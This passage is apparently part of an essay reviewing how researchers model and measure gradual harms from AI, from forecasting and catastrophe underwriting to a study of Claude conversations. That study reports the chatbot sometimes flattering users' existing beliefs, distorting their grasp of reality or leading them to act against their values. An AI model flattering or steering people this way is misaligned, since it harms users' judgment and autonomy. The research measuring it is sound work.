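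Philosophers dispute how common such cases are. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg argued that nobody had shown this sensitivity to be typical of nonlinear models. But people who model societies usually cannot tell whether a particular model is this sensitive. Running thousands of variants does not help if they all share the same structural mistake.

Thompson and Smith also warn that researchers often make claims about "model-land", a world in which the model is perfect, as if they were claims about reality. Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, but anyone forecasting the climate of 2100 or AI's effects on society has to extrapolate. Thompson and Smith recommend testing models on data not used to build them and, where that is impossible, asking experts how wrong the model might be.

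Park and colleagues' paper is an example of how easily a model's results can turn into claims about the world. They call their threshold a hypothesis, yet write that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They estimate K for real AI systems by averaging scores on four benchmarks and conclude that several are already past the threshold. They also report that one AI-free day in five preserves 92% more capability, an increase from 0.159 to 0.305 on a scale with a maximum of 1. *Different modelling purposes* (2019) warns that confusion about what a model is for can fatally weaken a project while making it seem better than it is.

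Forecasts of when AI will match people at most valuable work have similar gaps. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes, which it needs to check its accuracy, and that no one has independently validated its most influential models. They recommend using forecasts to build scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around one date. They also point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance is of little use to an official unless she knows how her own decision would change that chance. Models of structural harm are even harder to check, because people do not agree on what would count as the outcome.

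*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and a separate team of underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. US insurers already have to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta, though this has never happened. A scenario with a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and damage of $40 billion, for example, would add $200 million a year to expected losses. Over time, the scenarios would cover more events that nobody had previously imagined, and writing down the details might also make some fears look less likely.

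This process can only partly answer Kauffman's objection that nobody can list all the possibilities, because some would still be missing. Underwriters would still have no past claims to learn from. The mathematics also treats harm as separate events, each with a date and a loss, which suits a bomb better than a slow decline in influence. Scenario writers could break a gradual harm into dated steps, but they would then need a model of how one step leads to the next.

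### Checking models against real conversations

Some of what the models describe can already be measured. *Who's in Charge?*, which Anthropic researchers wrote with two people who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated each relevant conversation on a scale from none to severe. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

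About 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, most often because the chatbot flattered a belief the user already held. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, the user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had written, which they later regretted. These are probably underestimates, because the transcripts don't reveal cases where the user never realised what happened or never returned to say so.

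Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A model with one average user would not capture this difference. Users also gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, which fits the assumption that people willingly choose help that weakens them. Among rated conversations, the share with such potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

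The study does not test the three models of reliance directly. It does not count a lost skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, and it does not measure what anyone could do without AI. It also examines single conversations, while the feared harm builds up over many. If every conversation carried the same 0.048% risk, someone who had one a day would have a 16% chance of adopting a distorted belief at least once within a year. But the risk is concentrated in certain subjects and among vulnerable people, so the true share of users affected is probably lower, and that share cannot be calculated from separate transcripts.

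Researchers who tested the same people without AI every few months could estimate how fast skills fade and whether they recover. Outages would make such a study more informative. If Park and colleagues are right, teams that lose access to AI more often should do better on the unaided tests. If Meng is right about people under pressure, those teams may use AI more heavily after an outage than they did before it.
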